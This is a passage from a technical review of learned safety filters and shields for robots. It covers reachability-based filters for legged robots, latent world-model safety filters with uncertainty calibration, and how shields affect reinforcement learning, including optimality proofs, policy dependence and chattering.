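Lin and colleagues tested their filter on the task policy from *Agile But Safe* in 100 simulated trials per method, with loads and floor friction near the limits of what the policy had trained on. The policy collided in 25% of runs on its own, in 20% with its original shield and in 9% with the new filter. The original shield prevented only a fifth of the collisions, compared with three-quarters in He and colleagues' test. The obstacles may explain part of this difference. Their radius varied from 10 centimetres to 1 metre, the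 same range the new filter had trained on, whereas He and colleagues had trained their policy on cylinders with a radius of 40 centimetres. The robot was also slower with the new filter, averaging 1.22 m/s compared with 2.03 m/s with the original shield.

Both the disturbance estimate and the calibration were necessary. The robot collided in 35% of runs without the disturbance estimate, more often than with no filter, and in 19% without calibration.

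The hardware test used a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half of the runs, an oil-soaked tarpaulin covered the floor in front of the first obstacle.

| Successful runs on a real Go1 | Normal floor | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| *Agile But Safe* task policy alone | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With its original shield | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With the new filter | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Four other controllers, no filter | 10 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
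| Four other controllers, new filter | 37 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The gap between 2 and 8 successes on the slippery floor is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten runs each. The other controllers combined two route planners with two walking policies, and the filter needed no retraining for any of them. One planner headed for the goal and ignored obstacles.

The filter can still react too late, because the robot has to slip before the disturbance estimate rises. It was also too cautious for narrow corridors, so Lin and colleagues switched off the calibration there and ignored everything outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. Without calibration, the filter made no allowance for network errors, even though narrow corridors leave the least room for them.

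### Staying safe after the landing

A reach-avoid value does not account for anything that happens after the robot reaches its target, so when a Unitree Go2 jumps across a gap, it does not cover falls after landing. To prevent these falls, *Winning a Won Game* computes two values, each against the worst push within a limit. The first, the "stay" value, identifies the states on the far side from which the robot can remain there safely forever. The second uses only those states as its target and counts any other landing on the far side as a failure.

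The task policy in this experiment only gives commands for walking towards the far side, so the filter has to turn them into a run-up, a crouch and a jump. The table compares three filters, each tested in 1,000 simulated episodes in which an adversary could push the torso with a force of up to 30 newtons.

| What the filter requires (simulation) | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Reached it and stayed safe |
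|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach it and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The robot got across almost as often with the second filter as with the third, but more than a quarter of its crossings with the second filter ended in a failure. A real Go2 with the third filter also made the jump and stayed upright, though the paper gives no success count for hardware. The paper's proofs apply to exact values, and it notes that they do not automatically extend to learned values.

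### FAITH: when no safe action is left

A hard enough push to a humanoid robot endangers anyone standing next to it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter for a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. It counts as a failure any state in which part of the robot enters a protected zone around the person, but a fall by itself is not a failure. After a hard push, the robot may have no action available that keeps it out of that zone.

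Many filters choose the safe action closest to the one the task policy proposed, which is called a projection onto the set of safe actions. If no action is safe, this rule selects nothing. For example, the cart 0.9 metres from the wall at 2 m/s cannot stop in time. Full braking would still make the impact much gentler, but the projection rule cannot select it because it does not rank unsafe actions.

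Zhang and colleagues replace the rule with a sum that always has a lowest value:

‖a − a₀‖² + λ · max( 0, Q(s, a) + δ ).

Here a₀ is the proposed action and a is the action the robot executes. Q is the safety critic's score, which is above zero if the critic predicts a violation, and δ is a small margin. The first term measures how far the filter changes the proposal, and the second measures the predicted danger. If the proposal is safe, keeping it unchanged makes both terms zero. If no action is safe, a large λ makes the filter choose the least dangerous one.

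Suppose the task policy proposes that the cart hold its speed, δ is zero and the cart decides every 0.1 seconds. The cart would need 30 centimetres more than it has to stop if it held its speed for one more step and then braked fully, and 10 centimetres more if it braked fully at once. With λ at 10, the sum is lowest when the cart brakes at only about 0.5 m/s². Full braking gives the lowest sum once λ is above about 42.

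The method uses three networks. The safety critic learns from the discounted safety equation used in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real. A *backup actor* learns which action has the lowest score in each state, and the critic's training uses that action as the best continuation. The *correction network* takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction in a single pass. It is trained to lower the sum above over many recorded and random proposals. The finished robot needs only the task policy and the correction network. In two small test problems, using the correction network was 18 times as fast as searching through 1,025 random actions.

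The task policy trains with the filter in place and receives only the task reward. Zhang and colleagues use an existing theorem to prove that training this way with a perfect filter can find the best safe policy. Their filter is approximate, and they state that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller".

In a test with a mass on a line, much like the cart, safety depended strongly on λ. The reward was highest outside the permitted stretch of the line, so maximizing the reward meant leaving it. With the chosen λ, the mass stayed inside in every run that began from a state where this was possible. It stayed inside in 99.99% of runs with half that λ, but in only 0.01% with a quarter of it.

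The humanoid's simulated results cover 4,096 runs per task. In *Walking-Avoid*, the robot follows walking commands near protected zones. In *Push-Avoid*, it also receives a push at the start. The simpler filter in the table treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly. It corrects the walking command of a policy that trained without a filter. Higher filter settings allow the robot to approach a protected zone faster.

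| Simulated G1 | Walking-Avoid: safe runs | Walking-Avoid: return | Push-Avoid: safe runs | Push-Avoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simpler filter, setting 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simpler filter, setting 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH kept 97% of the return (total reward) earned without a filter, with about 2 unsafe runs in 4,096. The simpler filter at setting 1 earned the same return with about 12 unsafe runs, so FAITH's advantage is real but small. In Push-Avoid, FAITH led the simpler filter by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, and the robot still entered the protected zone in about one run in seven. In the runs where every method failed, the robot intruded on average about 7% less deeply with FAITH than with the best of the simpler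 filters, but the results varied widely.

The robot's behaviour after a push differed more clearly. It regained its balance and stayed clear of the zone after a light push, but gave up its balance and fell away from the zone after a strong one. This happened because the filter gives clearance priority over staying upright, not because of any reward term. The robot also protected its head and hands as it fell, partly because the reward penalised contact forces on those parts most heavily.

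Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both reactions on a real G1, using cardboard-style boxes in place of the person. They report no safety rate for the hardware tests, and their measure of harm in simulation does not include how hard the robot hits someone.

### Finding the states a value network gets wrong

The training data for a humanoid's value network lacks many of the states that follow a hard push. To fill this gap, *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy to steer the robot into unfamiliar states. Simply placing the simulated robot in random poses can make its feet overlap with the floor, which causes the simulator to produce nonsensical results.

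Their value network predicts whether a fixed balancing policy can bring a G1 back to a steady stance within three seconds. An additional network learns to reproduce the first one's predictions on the same data. The two tend to disagree about states that neither has seen, so their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The value network and its companion learn from all the simulated runs so far.
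2. An *explorer* policy learns to reach states with high uncertainty, while avoiding those that the network confidently considers lost.
3. The balancing policy takes over in each newly found state, and the simulator records whether the robot recovers.
4. These runs join the training data, and the cycle starts again.

The explorer has seven controls, which adjust a walking robot's hip joints and can push its torso with up to 50 newtons. Feng and colleagues limited it to these because exploring with all the joints would have been far too slow. Thirty rounds took about six hours.

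They tested the network on simulated states that followed a one-second push of 100 newtons. At first, it recognised 67% of the states from which the robot could recover, and after training, 89%. For the most violent motions, the share rose from 43% to 87%. The trained network therefore raised fewer false alarms. However, about 6% of the states it accepted as recoverable were unrecoverable, which is the more dangerous mistake.

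The monitor switches control to the balancing policy when the predicted danger or the uncertainty is too high. The table shows how often the simulated robot fell in 4,096 trials at each push length. The degraded walking policy ran with heavy sensor noise and blackouts.

| Longest push | Normal policy: falls without monitor | With monitor | Degraded policy: falls without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
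| None | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.6% | 0.4% | 37.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.9% | 4.6% | 43.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 47.8% | 20.8% |

The monitor never interrupted the normal policy when nothing pushed the robot. With the degraded policy, it intervened in more than 93% of trials, so much of the benefit came from replacing a poor walking policy with a good balancing policy. With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall, so the remaining falls happened because the balancing policy could not prevent them. Feng and colleagues showed the monitor working on a real G1 but give no fall rates for that robot, and they have not calibrated the monitor's predictions.

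Under the hardest pushes, the monitor predicted with high confidence that the robot would fall, on average 0.58 seconds before its torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to start a less harmful fall. During an emergency stop, the controller in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tries to bring the robot to a stop on its feet until a learned value indicates that this is no longer possible, then switches to a policy trained for falling.

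*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) adds a protective fall as a third option for acrobatic manoeuvres, alongside finishing the manoeuvre or breaking it off and returning to a stance. When simulated conditions varied moderately more than in training, the robot began to fail at the manoeuvre. The abort policy still returned it to a stance from 89% of the states in which that policy took over, and the protective fall avoided hitting the head in almost all of them. How early the predictor raises the alarm depends on what it was trained to recognise. A network trained only on whether the episode ends in a fall often raises it too late for the robot to land on its feet.

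## Shields that work from camera images and learned world models

If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets fall out. Distance to the nearest obstacle doesn't help predict this, because the robot is supposed to touch the bag. A hand-written formula would have to track every sweet, and simulators handle soft bags and liquids poorly. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table, and a shield can learn from photographs that people have labelled this way.

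### World models

A *world model* is a network that learns from recorded images and actions how a robot's behavior affects its surroundings. An encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Feeding each prediction back into this network produces a simulated future without a physics simulator.

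The planner in Recovery RL's image-based tasks already worked this way. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Recovery RL, extended this approach in *Latent Space Safe Sets*. Their system learned which latent states had led to completed tasks, and its planner kept the robot close to them. This "safe set" was specific to one task and could exclude harmless states that no successful attempt had visited.

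### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, removed this dependence on the task by applying reachability analysis to latent states. They call the resulting shield a *latent safety filter* and build it as follows:

1. They train a world model on recordings that include failures.
2. They label each recorded image as a failure or not. A small network learns from these labels to compute a margin ℓ(z) for each latent state z, positive for failures and negative otherwise.
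3. A safety critic and a backup policy train entirely on the world model's predictions. Each practice run starts from a real recorded image and stays short (25 steps in one experiment), because longer predictions drift away from anything in the recordings.
4. When the robot is in use, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action. If the critic's score for the predicted state reaches the threshold, the backup policy acts instead.

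The critic uses the discounted safety equation from Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, with the learned margin in place of a measured distance. Because the labels only mark failures, training does not force the margin to rise steadily as a failure approaches. A threshold of −0.3 therefore does not correspond to a particular distance, and designers must find a suitable value by trial and error.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that drives at constant speed past a round obstacle, where the exact safe set is known. They chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based backup policy avoided it from 240 of these states, and a policy trained on the car's true position did so from 246. When the recordings contained no right turns, the critic rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

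### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the critic gave a warning at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the margin network detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

| 50 simulated runs per method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
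|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The SQRL-style critic used the same world model and failure labels as the latent safety filter, so the two filters differ mainly in how their critics learn. The drop from 18 toppling runs without a filter to 10 with the latent safety filter could be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks between the two filters is much clearer. With the SQRL-style filter at the stricter threshold, the robot toppled blocks about as often as with the latent safety filter but completed only a tenth as many tasks.

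For the experiment with the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs on a real Franka arm with two cameras: 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with a spill. They then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out.

On its own, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15. Three of those runs lost a single sweet, and the other lost about a quarter of the bag. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. It also worked with a human operator, blocking sharp upward pulls and slowing sideways swings.

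The filter still prevented spills when the bag had a new colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder, pretrained on a large collection of images, represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bag, but that the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

### When the model predicts an impossible escape

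Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how gaps in the recordings can make a filter dangerous. They had a world model predict what happens when a car drives into a forbidden area that is missing from the model's training images. In the predicted images, the car jumped out of the area to a safe position. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the area as safe.

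The predicted image looks perfectly ordinary, so inspecting it doesn't reveal the error. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the combination of current state and action is familiar. They train several additional networks (five for the robot arm) on the same recordings, each from a different random start. Each network predicts the next latent state as a bell curve, and the uncertainty u measures how much the networks disagree:

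u = H(average of the curves) − average of H(each curve),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a curve is. If all five networks predict the same wide curve, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is random, but the networks have learned how random it is. If each network predicts a narrow curve in a different place, the average is much wider than any single curve, so u is large. This usually means that the recordings contain too few similar cases.

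Their filter, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a failure. The margin becomes

max( ℓ(z), κ(u − ε) ),

where ε is the uncertainty limit and κ is a positive scaling factor. Training then proceeds as before. The backup policy learns to avoid states that lead to unfamiliar situations, so it can act before the robot is in one. If even the backup policy's action is too uncertain, an extended version stops the robot so that a person can take over.

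Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty limit ε by conformal prediction, using recordings kept out of training. For the block task in the next table, they took 100 recordings and found, for each one, the uncertainty that 95% of its steps stayed below. They set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound the number of dangerous predictions that the filter misses. Calibrating for those would require examples of situations the model has never seen.

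The calibration still mattered in a car test without any recorded failures. The critic detected 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but fewer than half with a limit 0.3 higher.

### Results with uncertain predictions

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested the filters with two task policies, one trained on rewards and the other on demonstrations.

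| Simulated block task | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| With latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Demonstration-trained policy alone | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| With latent safety filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| With UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The ordinary latent safety filter made the demonstration-trained policy less safe. Its world model was trained on recordings of the reward-trained policy, so the demonstration-trained policy probably led the robot into less familiar states. UNISafe reduced failures with both policies but intervened far more often than the ordinary filter, replacing 38% of the reward-trained policy's actions compared with 7%.

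Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm playing Jenga, where the robot had to take a block from a tower and place it on top. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter, but in 8% with UNISafe. The blocks were arranged essentially as in training, so this result doesn't show that UNISafe can handle other towers.

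More data can make the uncertainty check unnecessary. In another car test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful expert runs with different numbers of random ones. With 10 random runs, the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states) was 79% without the check and 93% with it. With 500 random runs, it was 97% with or without the check.

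### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement between networks reveals missing data, but networks trained on the same recordings can share an error. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car crossing a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle despite UNISafe.

The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues also failed. It compares the critic's estimates with each other, and here they all depended on the same wrong model.

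After every step, Cao and Bansal instead measure the gap between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the new camera image. Recent gaps determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the most dangerous score it can find within that radius. On the slippery patch the gap grew, so the filter intervened earlier and the car avoided the obstacle. The method also reduced failures in tests with a robot arm.

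The filter starts with the largest radius that calibration allows, because it has no measurements yet. It can shrink the radius later, but may need to measure an error before enlarging it again. Its guarantee limits how often the gap exceeds the radius, under stated conditions, but does not limit how often the robot crashes.

### Hazards that the camera cannot see

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C, but an ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature.

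With colour and thermal cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only a colour camera, it did so in 3 of 20. The colour images reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot by an estimated 22%, compared with 80% for the thermal images. A simple classifier was 87% accurate on the colour images, but this figure is misleading because most of the images showed safe states, and its balanced accuracy was 63%.

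Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. After training, the robot needed no thermal camera, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Predicting heat during training probably helped the model learn that lifting the pan prevents overheating. The earlier model, trained only on colour images, had wrongly predicted failure even when the robot lifted the pan.

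However, the additional training did not make the temperature visible in the colour images. The filter learned to lift the pan but could not time the lift exactly, so it lifted the pan earlier and at more varied temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera did. Lifting the pan too soon is acceptable if it does little harm.

In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images could show a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle had rice in it beforehand. With only a camera, the world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

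Kim and colleagues used conformal prediction to set a separate threshold for each model, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. The camera-only shield then had to intervene at a predicted risk of 2%, compared with 24% for the shield with touch. Calibration made the camera-only shield about as safe as the one with touch, and both allowed spills in 7 of 50 runs with a full bottle. But it also made the camera-only shield block most harmless movements. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only shield allowed it in 18% of runs, compared with 60% for the shield with touch.

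Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, provide a way to measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse. They group recorded actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken from similar latent states. If a cell contains both safe and dangerous actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse them all to stop the dangerous ones. For example, if 300 of 1,000 safe actions fall into such cells, the filter must refuse at least 30% of safe actions to stop every recorded dangerous one. A classifier that makes finer distinctions can refuse fewer safe actions, unless the latent states are identical.

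The encoder can cause this problem even when the hazard is visible in the image. It is trained to keep information that helps predict the next latent state, so it may discard a detail that matters only for safety. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a visual navigation task, all calibrated to miss the same share of dangerous actions. The best design left the world model unchanged and gave the filter its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. With this design, the filter rejected the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals. A separate encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, but not information missing from the image, such as the temperature of the wax or the contents of an opaque bottle.

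### CrossSafe: one critic for several robots

The filters for the sweets and the Jenga tower each learned from recordings of a single robot. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one safety critic and one backup policy for several two-armed robots. The latent state comes from HoloBrain-0, a large pretrained robot model, and describes each moving part of the arms separately, along with its speed and surroundings. The same networks can therefore control arms with different numbers of joints. CrossSafe trains in a simulator instead of a world model and uses the measured distance to an obstacle as its margin.

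Tabbara and colleagues simulated five robots on five tasks, such as stacking bowls. They trained the filter on four robots at a time, leaving out each robot in turn, and tested it on all five. A conventional planner controlled the arms but had no information about an obstacle that always lay in their path.

| Simulated two-armed robots | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64.1% | 32.2% |
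| CrossSafe, robots used in training | 39.8% | 23.7% |
| CrossSafe, robot left out of training | 49.8% | 29.4% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five robots when each was left out of training. One of these was a Franka with seven joints per arm, although the filter had trained only on six-joint arms. On the fifth robot, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. With filters trained on a single robot, unfamiliar robots collided in 54.4% of runs, so training on four robots helped only slightly.

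The discount factor may explain part of the high collision rate. With γ at 0.9 and 25 decisions per second, a crash one second ahead has a weight of only about 7% in the critic's score, so a filter with its threshold at 0 may intervene too late. The full calculation takes 73 milliseconds, while each simulated control step lasts 40, so a real robot would need faster hardware or less frequent decisions.

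### Shields for large pretrained policies

A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because one such policy can perform many tasks, its shield may need to enforce a different rule for each task. Nakamura and colleagues' filter needs a new critic for every additional rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) instead trains one critic and one backup policy that receive the safety rule as a sentence. It also tests how well eleven vision-language models judge whether a failure has occurred.

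CrossSafe uses part of a large pretrained model to interpret images, but it protects a conventional planner. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a shield to a pretrained vision-language-action policy without retraining the policy. The shield represents the gripper and nearby objects as ellipsoids and changes each action as little as possible to keep the gripper's ellipsoid away from the obstacles. If no safe action exists, the robot makes an emergency stop.

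*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) also works without a learned critic. Before each movement, its shield tests about 1,000 nearby arm positions for collisions and builds a region around the current position. If the region passes a statistical test, then with 99.5% confidence at most 2% of it would cause a collision. The shield then shortens any movement that would leave the region. In tests with three policies on two types of robot, in simulation and on hardware, collisions stayed below the expected rate.

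X-Safe needs the shape and position of every object, and like the ellipsoid shield, it only prevents collisions. Neither would stop a robot from lifting the bag of sweets by the wrong end. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes formal support as weak for long tasks that involve contact.

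## How a shield changes what the robot learns

A shield that is active during training also determines what experience the robot gains, and researchers disagree about whether this harms its learning. Critics argue that the shield may keep the robot from actions that would have led to a better policy. They also argue that it hides the consequences of bad actions the robot proposes, because the robot never experiences the crashes they would have caused, and that the robot may come to depend on the shield and fail without it. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a shield can force a finished policy into safe but inferior behaviour.

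*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers can completely separate safety from performance. It proves that a robot with a good enough shield, both in training and in use, can earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

### The filtered decision process

Oh and colleagues treat the shield as part of the robot's environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action the robot executes when the task policy proposes a in state s. In the *filtered decision process*, the learner chooses a, but the reward and the next state depend on φ(s, a). The learner receives no information about the shield. FAITH, the humanoid filter, also trains its task policy this way.

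The theorem requires a *perfect shield*. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to is in the largest safe set. A perfect shield always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Oh and colleagues prove three claims about it:

1. The robot never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
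3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then with the same shield it also comes within ε of the best policy that never fails.

These claims assume that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards have a fixed limit, and that the robot's physics, the rewards and the shield stay the same throughout training. Recovery RL doesn't meet the last condition because its shield keeps learning. The second claim also requires that the algorithm still meet its own conditions for convergence with the shield on, such as trying every action often enough.

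The proof of the third claim compares two equations. In the filtered process, the best value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · E[V(s′)] ],

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a). For a robot that may choose only safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] ].

The shield outputs only safe actions, and it can output any safe action because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, so the two equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best values are equal. A policy whose proposals pass through the shield earns the same reward in both settings, so if it is within ε of the best in one, it is within ε of the best in the other.

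Suppose the cart can accelerate, hold its speed, brake gently or brake fully, and only the two braking commands are safe. The shield replaces the other two with full braking. Three of the learner's commands now brake fully and one brakes gently, so its best option is the same as if it had only the two safe commands. This is true whichever safe action the shield substitutes.

If full braking is the best choice, the robot earns the same reward for proposing to accelerate as for proposing to brake, because the shield brakes either way. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer braking, and without the shield it might accelerate into the wall. This dependence doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only robots that keep their shield. The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes.

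### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal among four pillars inside a square wall. In another, it had to drive as fast as possible around a circle without crossing a wall. They trained the task policy with Soft Actor-Critic.

The shield was built from a safety critic and a backup policy, which were first trained for 2 million steps using distance to the nearest obstacle. One version of the shield relied on the critic's score. Before each action, the other version simulated a fallback of up to 100 steps, which had to bring the car almost to a standstill without a violation.

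The car had no violations with the simulation-based shield in any of the five training runs on each task. It had some with the critic-based shield, but fewer than with either of two unshielded methods. The shielded policies earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones on both tasks. On the circle task, the simulation-based shield also sped up learning and led to the highest final reward.

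These results show that a good shield need not reduce performance, but they don't test the theorem directly. Neither shield was perfect, and nobody calculated the best safe policy for comparison. The critic-based shield's threshold was also tuned on each task for high reward and few violations. The violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps of training the task policy, not the 2 million steps used for the shield.

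### What an over-cautious shield costs

Real shields usually block some safe actions. Suppose a reward of 10 is three steps away by a safe route, but the shield blocks that route and leaves only a six-step one. With a discount factor of 0.95, the value falls from 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57 to 10 × 0.95⁶ = 7.35, a loss of 14%. More training cannot recover this loss, because the robot can never take the shorter route. The same proof then shows only that the robot can learn the best policy this shield permits.

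The loss can be much larger. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for groups of agents that must reach targets without colliding. With the stricter shield, trained agents did only slightly better than agents that moved at random. With the less strict one, they reached many more targets and still had no collisions.

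A shield can become less strict as it gathers data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a range of plausible models and permits every policy that is safe enough under all of them. As the data narrow this range, the learner can approach the best reward. But the robot may need to try blocked actions to learn that they are safe, so *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between safety and exploration. The critics' first complaint therefore holds for shields that have to learn their own limits.

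### Removing the shield after training

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each one 100 times with a shield and 100 times without. They concluded that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield. Dependence was much more widespread in the spacecraft task than in the pendulum task, where it was clear only in some agents that had learned from the executed actions instead of the actions they had proposed.

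The table shows one of the docking experiments, in which the spacecraft moves in two dimensions and must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. The shield simulates a backup controller and switches to it when necessary. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that updates a policy using only data from the current version of that policy.

| How the agents trained | Docked with shield | Docked without shield | Steps over the limit per run without shield |
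|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Shield, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Shield, trained on executed actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |

The lack of a penalty for speeding explains much of the drop from 92% to 34%, which would otherwise look like strong evidence that the shield made the agents dependent. Agents that had never trained with a shield showed a similar gap, from 73% to 27%, if they had received no penalty. Agents that were penalized for speeding in training, but not prevented from it, learned to dock safely without help.

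A penalty for triggering the shield helped less reliably. In this experiment it left a large gap between results with and without the shield, but when the spacecraft moved in three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs with the shield and 92% without it. Hamilton and colleagues still recommend this penalty when violations during training are unacceptable.

The last row of the table also bears on action relabelling, which Daneshmand and colleagues warned biases algorithms like PPO. In that row, PPO failed almost completely when it learned from the executed actions instead of the proposed ones. If the shield stays fixed and is treated as part of the environment, the proposed action is the one the current policy chose.

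*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports a clearer case of dependence. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The safety filter plans 20 steps ahead and changes each command as little as possible. Some policies were trained with the filter, started every episode in a state from which it could keep the drone safe, and lost reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. The highest possible return was 250.

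| How the drone trained | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in commands with filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

With the smaller correction penalty, the drone had the best return with the filter but could hardly fly the course without it. The larger penalty removed this difference but lowered the return by about 3 points. The drone still broke its limits without the filter, so an equal return without the filter doesn't show that the filter has become unnecessary.

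The policies trained without the filter lost up to 22 points when it was added, because they had learned to fly where the filter blocked them.

### Repeated overrides

A task policy that doesn't account for its shield may keep proposing the same unsafe action. Suppose the cart's task policy always proposes driving at the wall. The shield brakes, which gives the cart a little more room to stop. The task policy then regains control and speeds up until the shield brakes again. This cycle, which control engineers call *chattering*, wastes energy and makes the robot move in jerks.

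Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how much the commands changed from step to step. Training with the filter and a correction penalty of 1 cut this figure from 16.4 to 7.5, and a penalty of 10 cut it to 3.8. The filter isn't necessary for this reduction, since unfiltered training with a violation penalty of 1 cut the figure to 3.2, though with a lower return.

A real Crazyflie drone then flew with policies trained in simulation, with the filter active in every flight. The policy trained without the filter or a violation penalty had a return of 264, and the one trained with both had a return of 316. Training with the penalty alone gave a return of 312 and smoother commands. In these flights, training with the filter had little advantage over a well-chosen penalty. Its main benefit was fewer violations during training, 6% of steps compared with 14%.

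### Projection and replacement

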